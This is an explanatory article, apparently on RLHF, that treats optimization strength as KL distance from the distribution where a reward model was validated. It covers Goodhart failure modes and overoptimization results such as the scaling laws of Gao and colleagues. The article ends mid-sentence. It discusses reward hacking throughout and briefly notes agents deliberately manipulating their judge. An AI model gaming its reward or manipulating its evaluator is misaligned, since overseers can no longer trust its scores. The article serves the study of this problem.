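# Optimization strength as distance from the distribution where a reward model was validated

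## What does it mean for a reward model to be validated?

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another AI system, usually a language model, in place of a human judge. Developers train it on records of human judgments, check it on judgments they held back, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. After enough adjustment, the outputs may no longer resemble the ones on which anybody checked the scores, and a high score is then weak evidence of quality. This suggests treating the strength of optimization as the distance between the language model's current outputs and those on which the developers found the reward model accurate.

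### Policies and preference data

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. For a fixed prompt *x*, the model is therefore a probability distribution over responses *y*, written π(y|x). Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and reward, call such a rule for choosing actions a policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied this view to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action.

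Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model pretrained on general text is trained to imitate human-written examples of the task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this with Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters had added. They explained that imitation was not enough because its objective does not distinguish inventing a fact from picking the wrong synonym, and because it pushes the model towards the bad examples in the dataset as well as the good ones.

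"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used preference data, which are records of which of two responses a judge preferred. Its published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Comparisons have a practical advantage over ratings. Ziegler and colleagues first tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that labelers' ratings drifted as the model's output changed.

To turn comparisons into a score, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. It gives every response a number *r(x, y)* and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two numbers:

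$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2.3 gives about 91%. Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this fixes only the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the fit unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues set zero at the average score of the human-written summaries.

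In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The training algorithm in these two papers is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The score is a proxy reward, a substitute for the human judgment that the developers care about.

### An average over one distribution

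The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons left out of training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses the standard definition of accuracy, which is the share of a finite set of preferences in which the chosen response scores above the rejected one, with half credit for a tie. This accuracy is an average over the particular mix of prompts and responses that the set came from. Applying it to a different mix requires assuming that errors are about as common there, and the accuracy alone gives no reason to believe that.

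Stiennon and colleagues tested the assumption more thoroughly than most, by evaluating their reward models on several datasets besides the Reddit comparisons. On summaries of news articles, which the reward models had never seen in training, the larger model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it preferred the original 97.2% of the time. But it did clearly worse than people on a familiar kind of text when labelers had improved a summary with small edits that made it shorter. It preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators.

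The same unevenness appears in newer systems. On most tasks in the *RewardBench 2* benchmark (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. The top scorer in the paper's table averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as a ban on a certain letter. A developer who read only the average would overestimate how well the model checks precise instructions.

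In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind, helpfulness or harmlessness. In the simplest version of their method, a large reward model learned from labels produced by a smaller one. Its accuracy averaged 1.01 percentage points below a ceiling set by training on the original labels when tested on its own dataset, and 6.37 points below on the others. The researchers attribute only 1.15 of those 6.37 points to the smaller model's labels, so about 5.2 points would remain even with the original labels. Some of that loss may come from differences in how the datasets' annotators worked and what they wanted, rather than from unfamiliar text, but the researchers say their tests cannot separate these causes.

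In RLHF, the new distribution comes from the policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's distribution. Malik and colleagues found signs that benchmark scores may not reveal this gap. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with results when the reward model chose the best of 16 responses. In 17 PPO runs the correlation was much weaker, and results dropped when the reward model was built from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on a different mix of prompts. They concluded that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF. However, a mismatch in base models is not a measured shift in responses, so the experiment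 supports the general caution more than it supports any one explanation.

The validated region of a reward model is the behaviour on which people have checked its scores and found them accurate enough. How accurate is enough depends on the use. An accuracy of 66% may be adequate for sorting drafts but far too low for a training target. How well a behaviour has been checked depends on how common it is. A test set of 1,000 responses contains about 100 examples of a style that makes up a tenth of the distribution, and probably none of a style that occurs once in 10,000. The validated region therefore has no clear boundary, and the reward model still returns scores for behaviour outside it.

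Validation also depends on who is judging. Ziegler and colleagues' summarization policy beat the human-written summaries in 96% of labelers' comparisons on Reddit posts, largely by copying whole sentences. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it was quick to check. A reward model can agree with such labelers on every summary and still be wrong about which summaries are good, and no measure of distance from the validation distribution will reveal that error.

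### Density ratio, KL divergence and chi-squared divergence

Measuring how far a policy has moved requires a fixed starting point, the reference policy π_ref, which is usually the language model before reinforcement learning. It stands in for the distribution on which the developers checked the reward model, and how well it does so depends on where the preference data came from.

The basic quantity is the density ratio, π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which is how many times more likely response y to prompt x is under the policy than under the reference policy.

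| Response | Reference policy | Policy | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the policy's own responses. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = 0.25 \ln 0.5 + 0.25 \ln 0.625 + 0.5 \ln 5 \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

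The chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio itself, again over the policy's own responses, minus one:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.625 + 0.5 \times 5 - 1 \approx 1.78$$

The KL and chi-squared divergences are both zero when the two policies are identical, and both infinite if the policy can produce something that the reference policy never would. Neither is strictly a distance, since swapping the two policies changes the value. They can also rank two policies differently. A second policy that always gives response A has a density ratio of 2 there, so its KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and its chi-squared divergence is 1. This policy is further from the reference than the first by KL but nearer by chi-squared, because chi-squared uses the full size of the first policy's fivefold increase in the rare response C, while KL uses only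 its logarithm, about 1.6.

The density ratio converts the average error under one distribution into the average error under the other. Suppose the reward model's score is off by 0.1 on A and on B, and by 0.6 on C, which was rare during validation. Weighted by the reference policy, the average error is 0.15. Weighted by the policy in the table, it is 0.35, although the reward model has not changed. The policy that always answers A has an average error of only 0.10. Distance raises the risk when the policy moves towards responses that the reward model scores inaccurately, and a single number for the distance doesn't show the direction.

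In practice, the ratios are far larger than in this example. Ziegler and colleagues let their policy for cheerful story continuations move 10 nats from the reference policy. An average log ratio of 10 means a typical response is about 22,000 times more likely than under the reference policy. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so a factor of only about 1.5 per token compounds to this ratio over a whole response.

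### The standard objective and where it came from

The standard RLHF objective rewards a high score and charges for distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *r* is the proxy reward and β sets the price of a nat. In practice the trainer subtracts β times the log density ratio from the score of each sampled response, which comes to the same thing on average. The objective has an exact solution:

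$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z(x)* only makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula, solve it for *r*, and put the result back into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes β ln *Z(x)* minus β times the KL divergence from π to π\*, and that is largest when the two policies coincide. At the optimum, then, the density ratio grows exponentially with the score. The policy in the table is the solution for β = 1 if C scores about 2.3 above A and 2.1 above B. Halve β, and gaps half as wide produce the same shift. An actual training run may stop well short of this optimum, as Ziegler and colleagues' did after two million sampled continuations.

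The penalty predates its use with reward models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, borrowed it from control theory to improve networks that generate melodies and molecules. They wrote their rewards by hand, drawing on rules of music theory, for example, and warned that such rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". The penalty preserved what the networks had learned from real data and kept their output varied.

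Two years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, gave a reason much closer to the idea of a validated region. They trained chat systems on a fixed batch of recorded conversations. An algorithm that always takes the highest of many noisy estimates tends to pick overestimates, and the estimates are noisiest where the batch has little data. The systems could not correct these errors by trying out new replies during training. Their penalty favoured replies to which a pretrained model assigned high probability, and which were therefore "likely to be in the batch".

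Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to large pretrained language models with a learned reward model, and gave three purposes for it. It keeps the policy's output varied, and it stops the policy "from moving too far from the range where r is valid". In their story-continuation tasks, it was also part of the task, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they removed it, the sentiment policy produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly". Stiennon and colleagues gave the first two purposes in nearly the same words.

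These purposes may require different values of β. A penalty that keeps sentences grammatical might be far too weak, or stronger than necessary, to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. A coding error in Ziegler and colleagues' work shows that one purpose can be met without the other. The error flipped the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language intact, and overnight the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text of the kind labelers had instructions to rate lowest.

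The KL penalty is now often weaker. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert describes a small fixed β as the modern habit, and notes that many recipes drop the penalty when a program can verify the answer and no learned reward model is involved. When a recipe does use a learned reward model, the concern Stiennon and colleagues had in 2020 still applies. Their reward model was trained on comparisons from "a relatively narrow distribution of summaries", and they did not know how hard they could optimize against it before its scores became useless. So they optimized to varying degrees and asked labelers to judge the results, and found that approval first rose and then fell as optimization increased.

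## Why should harder optimization lead away from the data the reward model was checked on?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation of why quality first rises and then falls under optimization. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covers, where the scores stop tracking quality.

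The argument behind this explanation has three steps:

1. A higher average score requires a greater distance from the reference policy, and each further gain costs more distance than the last.
2. The standard objective achieves its gain by moving probability to high-scoring responses that the reference policy rarely produces, and it moves more as β falls.
3. Accuracy on the reference policy's usual responses does not guarantee accuracy on the rare ones.

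Each of the three steps has a short mathematical justification. But all three can hold while true quality keeps rising, so the argument also depends on a premise about where reward models are inaccurate.

### What a higher score costs in distance

Suppose that, for some prompt, the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then a policy at a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average score by at most

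$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof. It uses an inequality that holds for any function *f* of the response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{f}\big]$$

This inequality follows from the standard RLHF objective. That objective can never exceed β ln *Z(x)*, its value at the optimum, and dividing by β and writing *f* for *r*/β gives the line above. Now choose *f* = *t*(*r* − μ) for some positive number *t*. For a Gaussian score, the average of e^{t(r−μ)} under the reference policy is e^{t²σ²/2}, so

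$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at *t* = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2K).

Because of the square root, doubling the gain quadruples the minimum distance. A gain of one standard deviation needs at least half a nat, a gain of two needs at least 2 nats, and a gain of four needs at least 8. The proof does not depend on the training method, so Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, describes the bound as a barrier that a better algorithm cannot break. He states it for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a Gaussian's, which includes every reward with a fixed minimum and maximum. Somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to K to the bound, so a reference policy that occasionally produces an exceptionally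 good response allows more reward per nat.

The bound applies to true reward as well as to the proxy. Aouad and colleagues prove it for true reward and add a separate ceiling set by the amount of preference data. A developer who avoids the risk by not letting the policy move therefore also gives up real improvement.

The bound works in only one direction, however, because a policy can move far from the reference policy and gain nothing. If the policy starts every answer with a greeting that the reference policy would use once in 22,000 answers, that alone adds 10 nats of KL divergence, and the answers may be no better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that changes unrelated to the reward can increase KL, and that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

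A policy also has no need to move further from the reference policy once it reaches the maximum score. Suppose a program gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, and the reference policy is right one time in six. A policy that drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions earns the full reward at a distance of ln 6, or about 1.8 nats. Mroueh notes that most learned reward models have no upper limit on their scores, so they rarely have such a stopping point.

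### What happens as β falls

At the optimum of the standard objective, the density ratio is proportional to e^{r/β}. If one response scores 1 point above another, the optimal policy multiplies the odds between them by e^{1/β}, which is 2.7 when β is 1, about 55 when β is 0.25, and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A rare response with a slightly higher score can therefore become more likely than a common one if β is low enough.

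With Gaussian scores, this reweighting shifts the whole bell curve up by σ²/β and leaves its width unchanged. The KL distance K is σ²/(2β²) nats. The gain is therefore exactly σ√(2K), so the standard objective achieves its reward with the smallest possible KL. The table sets σ to 1.

| β | Average gain | KL divergence (nats) | Reference responses scoring at least as high as the policy's average |
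|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 1 in 32,000 |

At β = 1, a validation set of 1,000 reference responses contains about 160 that score at least as high as the optimized policy's average, but at β = 0.25 it most likely contains none. The developers would then be relying on the reward model for a class of responses they never checked it on, even though the penalty still applies and the policy is optimal under it.

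But a response can score highly without being unfamiliar. One response may score four standard deviations above the mean because it combines several ordinary good qualities, each common in the reward model's training data. Another may get the same score because it contains a strange string that no labeler ever read. The reweighting formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, since it depends only on the score and the reference probability.

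The formula also describes only the end point of training, and the path there can be worse. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses REINFORCE, a basic predecessor of PPO that makes responses more likely in proportion to their reward. The paper constructs a single-prompt problem in which the reference policy already gives the best response at least one time in six. The algorithm optimizes the correct reward, with no sampling noise. Average reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best response first falls to an exponentially small value, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps.

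A KL penalty does not prevent this. Huang and colleagues explain that the penalty must be weak for the policy to come close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty allows the detour. KL averages over the policy's own responses, so a response that the policy has almost stopped giving hardly affects it. Their construction is a worst case, and they expect but do not prove that the same happens in real language models. But it shows that optimization itself can move a policy away from good, well-covered responses, even when the reward model has no error.

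### What accuracy on familiar responses guarantees

Let *e(y)* be the reward model's error on a response, its score minus the true reward, and let *w(y)* be the density ratio. An average over the policy's responses is the same as an average over the reference policy's responses weighted by *w*. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the sizes of its two factors, then gives

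$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w\,|e|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\cdot\;\mathrm{RMS}_{\mathrm{ref}}(e)$$

RMS is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. The chi-squared divergence appears because the average of *w*² under the reference policy equals the average of *w* under the policy.

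Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a version of this for the average error, measuring distance from the distribution on which the reward model was trained. The guarantee disappears if the policy can produce something that this distribution never includes. They also show that the factor measuring this distance is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses, so new kinds of prompt can weaken the guarantee even when the policy has not changed.

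If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and the chi-squared divergence is 99, the bound on the average error is 0.1 × √100, or 1. When scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. The average error can also reach 1. Suppose the reward model is exactly right on 99% of the reference policy's responses and gives a score of 1 to the remaining 1%, whose true reward is 0. Its root-mean-square error is 0.1. A policy that produces only the misjudged responses, in their original proportions, has a chi-squared divergence of 99 and an average error of 1.

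But the bound is only an upper limit, and the actual error can be well below it because the bound ignores the direction in which the policy has moved. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the policy that favoured C had an average error of 0.35, just under its bound of 0.354. The policy that always answered A had an error of 0.10, well under its bound of 0.30.

With Gaussian scores, the factor √(1 + χ²) equals e^K for the optimal policies in the table above, which is 1.6 at half a nat and about 3,000 at 8 nats. The bound becomes too loose to be useful long before 8 nats, but the reward model may still be accurate there. Neural networks often generalize beyond their training data, as Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model did on news summaries. The bound doesn't reflect this because it assumes nothing about how the errors on different responses are related.

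### Low error and high regret

Training a reward model to a very small error may not solve the problem, because how small the error must be depends on the data distribution. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) measures failure by regret, which is how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. The paper proves that a low enough expected error on the data distribution guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can lead to a policy with high regret.

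The two results are compatible because "low enough" depends on the data distribution, and a distribution can make some behaviour arbitrarily rare. If the misjudged class in the example above shrinks from 1% of responses to 1 in 10,000, the root-mean-square error drops to 0.01, and a random check of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing the flaw. A policy that maximizes the score without any penalty still produces only misjudged responses, and its true reward is still zero.

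A KL penalty helps here if it is strong enough. Suppose half of the other responses deserve a reward of 0.8 and half deserve 0.2, and the reward model scores them correctly. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the misjudged responses only about 1% of the time. It is 0.7 nats from the reference policy and earns an average true reward of 0.79, close to the best possible. At β = 0.02, it gives the misjudged responses 81% of the time, at a distance of 7.2 nats, and its average true reward falls to 0.15. Nearly all of the real improvement comes in the first 0.7 nats, and the policy is much worse by 7.2 nats because it exploits the reward model's errors.

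Fluri and colleagues found that the mismatch between error and regret persists under the regularization that RLHF commonly uses. In the example, if the reward model makes a larger mistake and scores the misjudged responses 2 instead of 1, the policy collapses onto them even at β = 0.1.

These worst-case results show that a reward model can have low error and still have disastrous consequences, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. A network trained on many similar comparisons may be unlikely to misjudge one isolated class so badly. Still, the results invalidate the common inference that a reward model is safe to optimize just because its test error is low.

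### Selection on noise and failure at the extremes

The argument still needs a premise about the reward model's errors. That premise falls under Goodhart's law, economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people try to use it for control. Building on Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only extremal failure depends on distance from the data the reward model was checked on.

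Regressional failure occurs when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. If the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, responses with high scores tend to have positive errors. Suppose true reward accounts for 80% of the variance in the scores, noise accounts for 20%, both are Gaussian, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1. The top tenth of a validation set then has an average score of about 1.76 and an average true reward of about 1.40. These responses are all inside the validated region, so the developers have judgments of them and can measure and correct the overestimate. Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional failure as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

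Selection on noise alone need not make the policy worse. Gao and colleagues work out the Gaussian case, in which the expected true reward, given a proxy score *s* measured from its mean, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r_{\mathrm{true}} \mid s\,] \;=\; s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{true}) + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{noise})}$$

with true reward also measured from its mean. The fraction is a positive constant, so true reward rises with the proxy forever. With the 80:20 split, a policy at 8 nats has gained 4 points of proxy reward and 3.2 points of true reward. Its average error is about 0.8, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound at that distance allows an error of about 1,300. This policy's typical responses are ones that the reference policy would almost never give, and it is still improving. Garrabrant draws the practical conclusion that when regressional failure is the only kind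 present, the option with the highest proxy is still the best choice.

The result depends on the noise having thin tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tails of the error distribution determine whether excessive optimization is useless or harmful.

Causal failure occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers without making them more informative. Gao and colleagues expected causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their experiments.

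In adversarial failure, an agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, but Wang and colleagues now include deliberate manipulation of the judge among the mechanisms of reward hacking. Distance from the validation data is a poor guide to this kind of error, because the agent may find or create errors even where data are plentiful.

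In extremal failure, by contrast, the relationship between proxy and goal holds in the range where people observed it and breaks down outside that range. Garrabrant illustrates this with height as a proxy for basketball ability. Choosing a random seven-footer over a shorter but better player is ordinary selection on noise. But the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. His height had a different cause, so the usual connection between height and basketball ability no longer held.

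Garrabrant also gives a mathematical version, in which the proxy and the goal are correlated Gaussian quantities and only points within a fixed distance of the centre are allowed. With a correlation of 0.8 and a boundary at five standard deviations, the goal at first rises with the proxy, as it would without a boundary. It peaks at about 2.7 when the proxy is near 3.7. Beyond that, the boundary restricts the goal to a smaller and smaller range, and at the highest possible proxy value, 5, the goal is zero. Fewer than one point in 9,000 lies beyond the peak, so a check on 1,000 random points would probably show a strong correlation and no decline.

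Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes of extremal failure, which call for different remedies. Sometimes the proxy is too simple a model of a relationship that holds everywhere, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. More data or a more flexible model could then reveal the curve. In other cases the relationship changes, as when a wind gauge starts to read too low above the speed it was built for. No amount of data from ordinary winds would show that. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

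A reward model can fail in the same way. Gao and colleagues describe one trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It learns to reward length, and it keeps doing so after the policy has moved to lengths at which extra words no longer help. They thought extremal failure was the main cause of the fall in true quality they measured under heavy optimization. They reasoned partly by elimination, since Gaussian noise cannot produce a fall. They acknowledged that noise that violates their assumptions could also produce one, so a falling curve alone does not establish that the policy has left the region where the reward model was accurate.

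## What happens to true quality as the distance grows?

If a reward model's errors were only Gaussian noise, true quality would lag behind the score but never fall, whereas extremal failure would make true quality fall. To find out which happens, an independent judge must evaluate the policy's outputs at several distances from the reference policy.

### Human judgments at increasing distance

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty from run to run. A strong penalty kept the policy close to the supervised model it started from, and the weakest let it move about 250 nats away. Human labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit posters had written.

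Under light optimization, labelers liked the summaries more. With further optimization, their approval dropped below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. At 250 nats, the summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The researchers described such summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but still reflecting the rough gist of the post. Apparently the reward model still responded to content after it had stopped penalizing bad English.

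The researchers also tested a much simpler evaluator, ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. They used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest, with n up to 2,048. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. Overoptimization, where the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls, therefore doesn't require a neural network as the evaluator.

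Human judgments, however, are expensive and noisy. In Stiennon and colleagues' main evaluations, labelers agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time. Agreement fell to about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same optimized policy. Locating a peak precisely would take many human comparisons at every distance.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

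Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by letting a large reward model stand in for people. This gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 work on training GPT-3 to follow instructions. The researchers treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. The experiment had four steps:

1. A GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions.
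2. The gold model labeled 100,000 of these pairs. It always marked the response with the higher gold reward as the preferred one.
3. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold rewards at each distance.

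The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of 1, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting policy's average. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty, because the researchers had found that a penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards.

As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues summarized the gold curves with two formulas, in which *d* is the square root of the KL divergence:

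$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The first is for best-of-n sampling and the second for reinforcement learning. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the data and depend on the reward model. These βs are unrelated to the β that weights the KL penalty in the RLHF objective.

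The best achievable gain with Gaussian scores is σ√(2K), so a straight line in *d* is the natural starting point. The β term describes how the gold reward bends away from that line. Gao and colleagues connected the two terms to types of Goodhart failure. Selection on noise makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy reward, because part of the optimization selects for errors. They attributed the β term mostly to extremal failure.

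### How well the formulas predict

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the new results well. But 60 times as many samples raised *d* only from about 2.4 to 3.2, so the experiment tested the formula over a fairly short additional stretch of the curve.

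The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. The researchers found it by trying several candidates, and its slope is infinite at *d* = 0. That would violate the square-root bound, and they say the formula probably doesn't hold near the starting point. Replacing ln *d* with ln(1 + *d*) makes the slope finite but gave much worse predictions at larger distances. Using a power of *d* instead requires an additional coefficient, and the best fits used such a small power that the curve was nearly logarithmic anyway. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, although it eventually grew roughly in proportion to *d*.

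Both formulas therefore describe measured curves and are not derived from a theory. They are still useful for working out where the gold reward peaks and how quickly the gain disappears afterwards.

### Where the gold reward peaks

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so

$$d^{*}_{\mathrm{bon}} = \frac{\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}}{2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d^{*}_{\mathrm{bon}}) = \frac{\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}}$$

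For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln *d* − β, and setting it to zero gives ln *d* = α/β − 1, so

$$d^{*}_{\mathrm{RL}} = e^{\,\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} - 1}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^{*}_{\mathrm{RL}}) = \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\, d^{*}_{\mathrm{RL}}$$

Both slopes decrease as *d* grows, so these points are maxima.

In an example with invented coefficients, β is 0.2 for both methods, and α is 1.0 for best-of-n sampling and 0.6 for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = 2.5 (6.25 nats), with a gold reward of 1.25. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e² ≈ 7.4 (about 55 nats), with a gold reward of 1.48.

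| KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | below 0 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | below 0 | 1.39 |
| 400 | 20 | below 0 | 0.02 |

In the example, best-of-n sampling needs about 1,400 samples per prompt to reach peak true quality. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples, so in practice nobody would go that far. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because a developer can keep training. The two methods use KL very differently, and Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare how much each method optimizes.

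Some features of the curves don't depend on the coefficients. The predicted gain returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-n sampling, and at about 7.4 times (e²) for reinforcement learning. Stopping at half the KL divergence of the peak gives 91% of the maximum gain with best-of-n sampling and 95% with reinforcement learning. If the formulas hold, a developer who is unsure where the peak lies loses little by stopping early.

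The peak of a reinforcement learning run is harder to predict because the ratio α/β appears in an exponent. In the example, reducing β by 10% moves that peak from about 55 nats to about 106, while the same change moves the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 nats to 7.7. A small error in coefficients fitted early in training can therefore cause a large error in the predicted safe distance.

The formula also suggests a benefit from collecting new judgments during training. Suppose a developer divides a total distance *d* into *k* equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh responses before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

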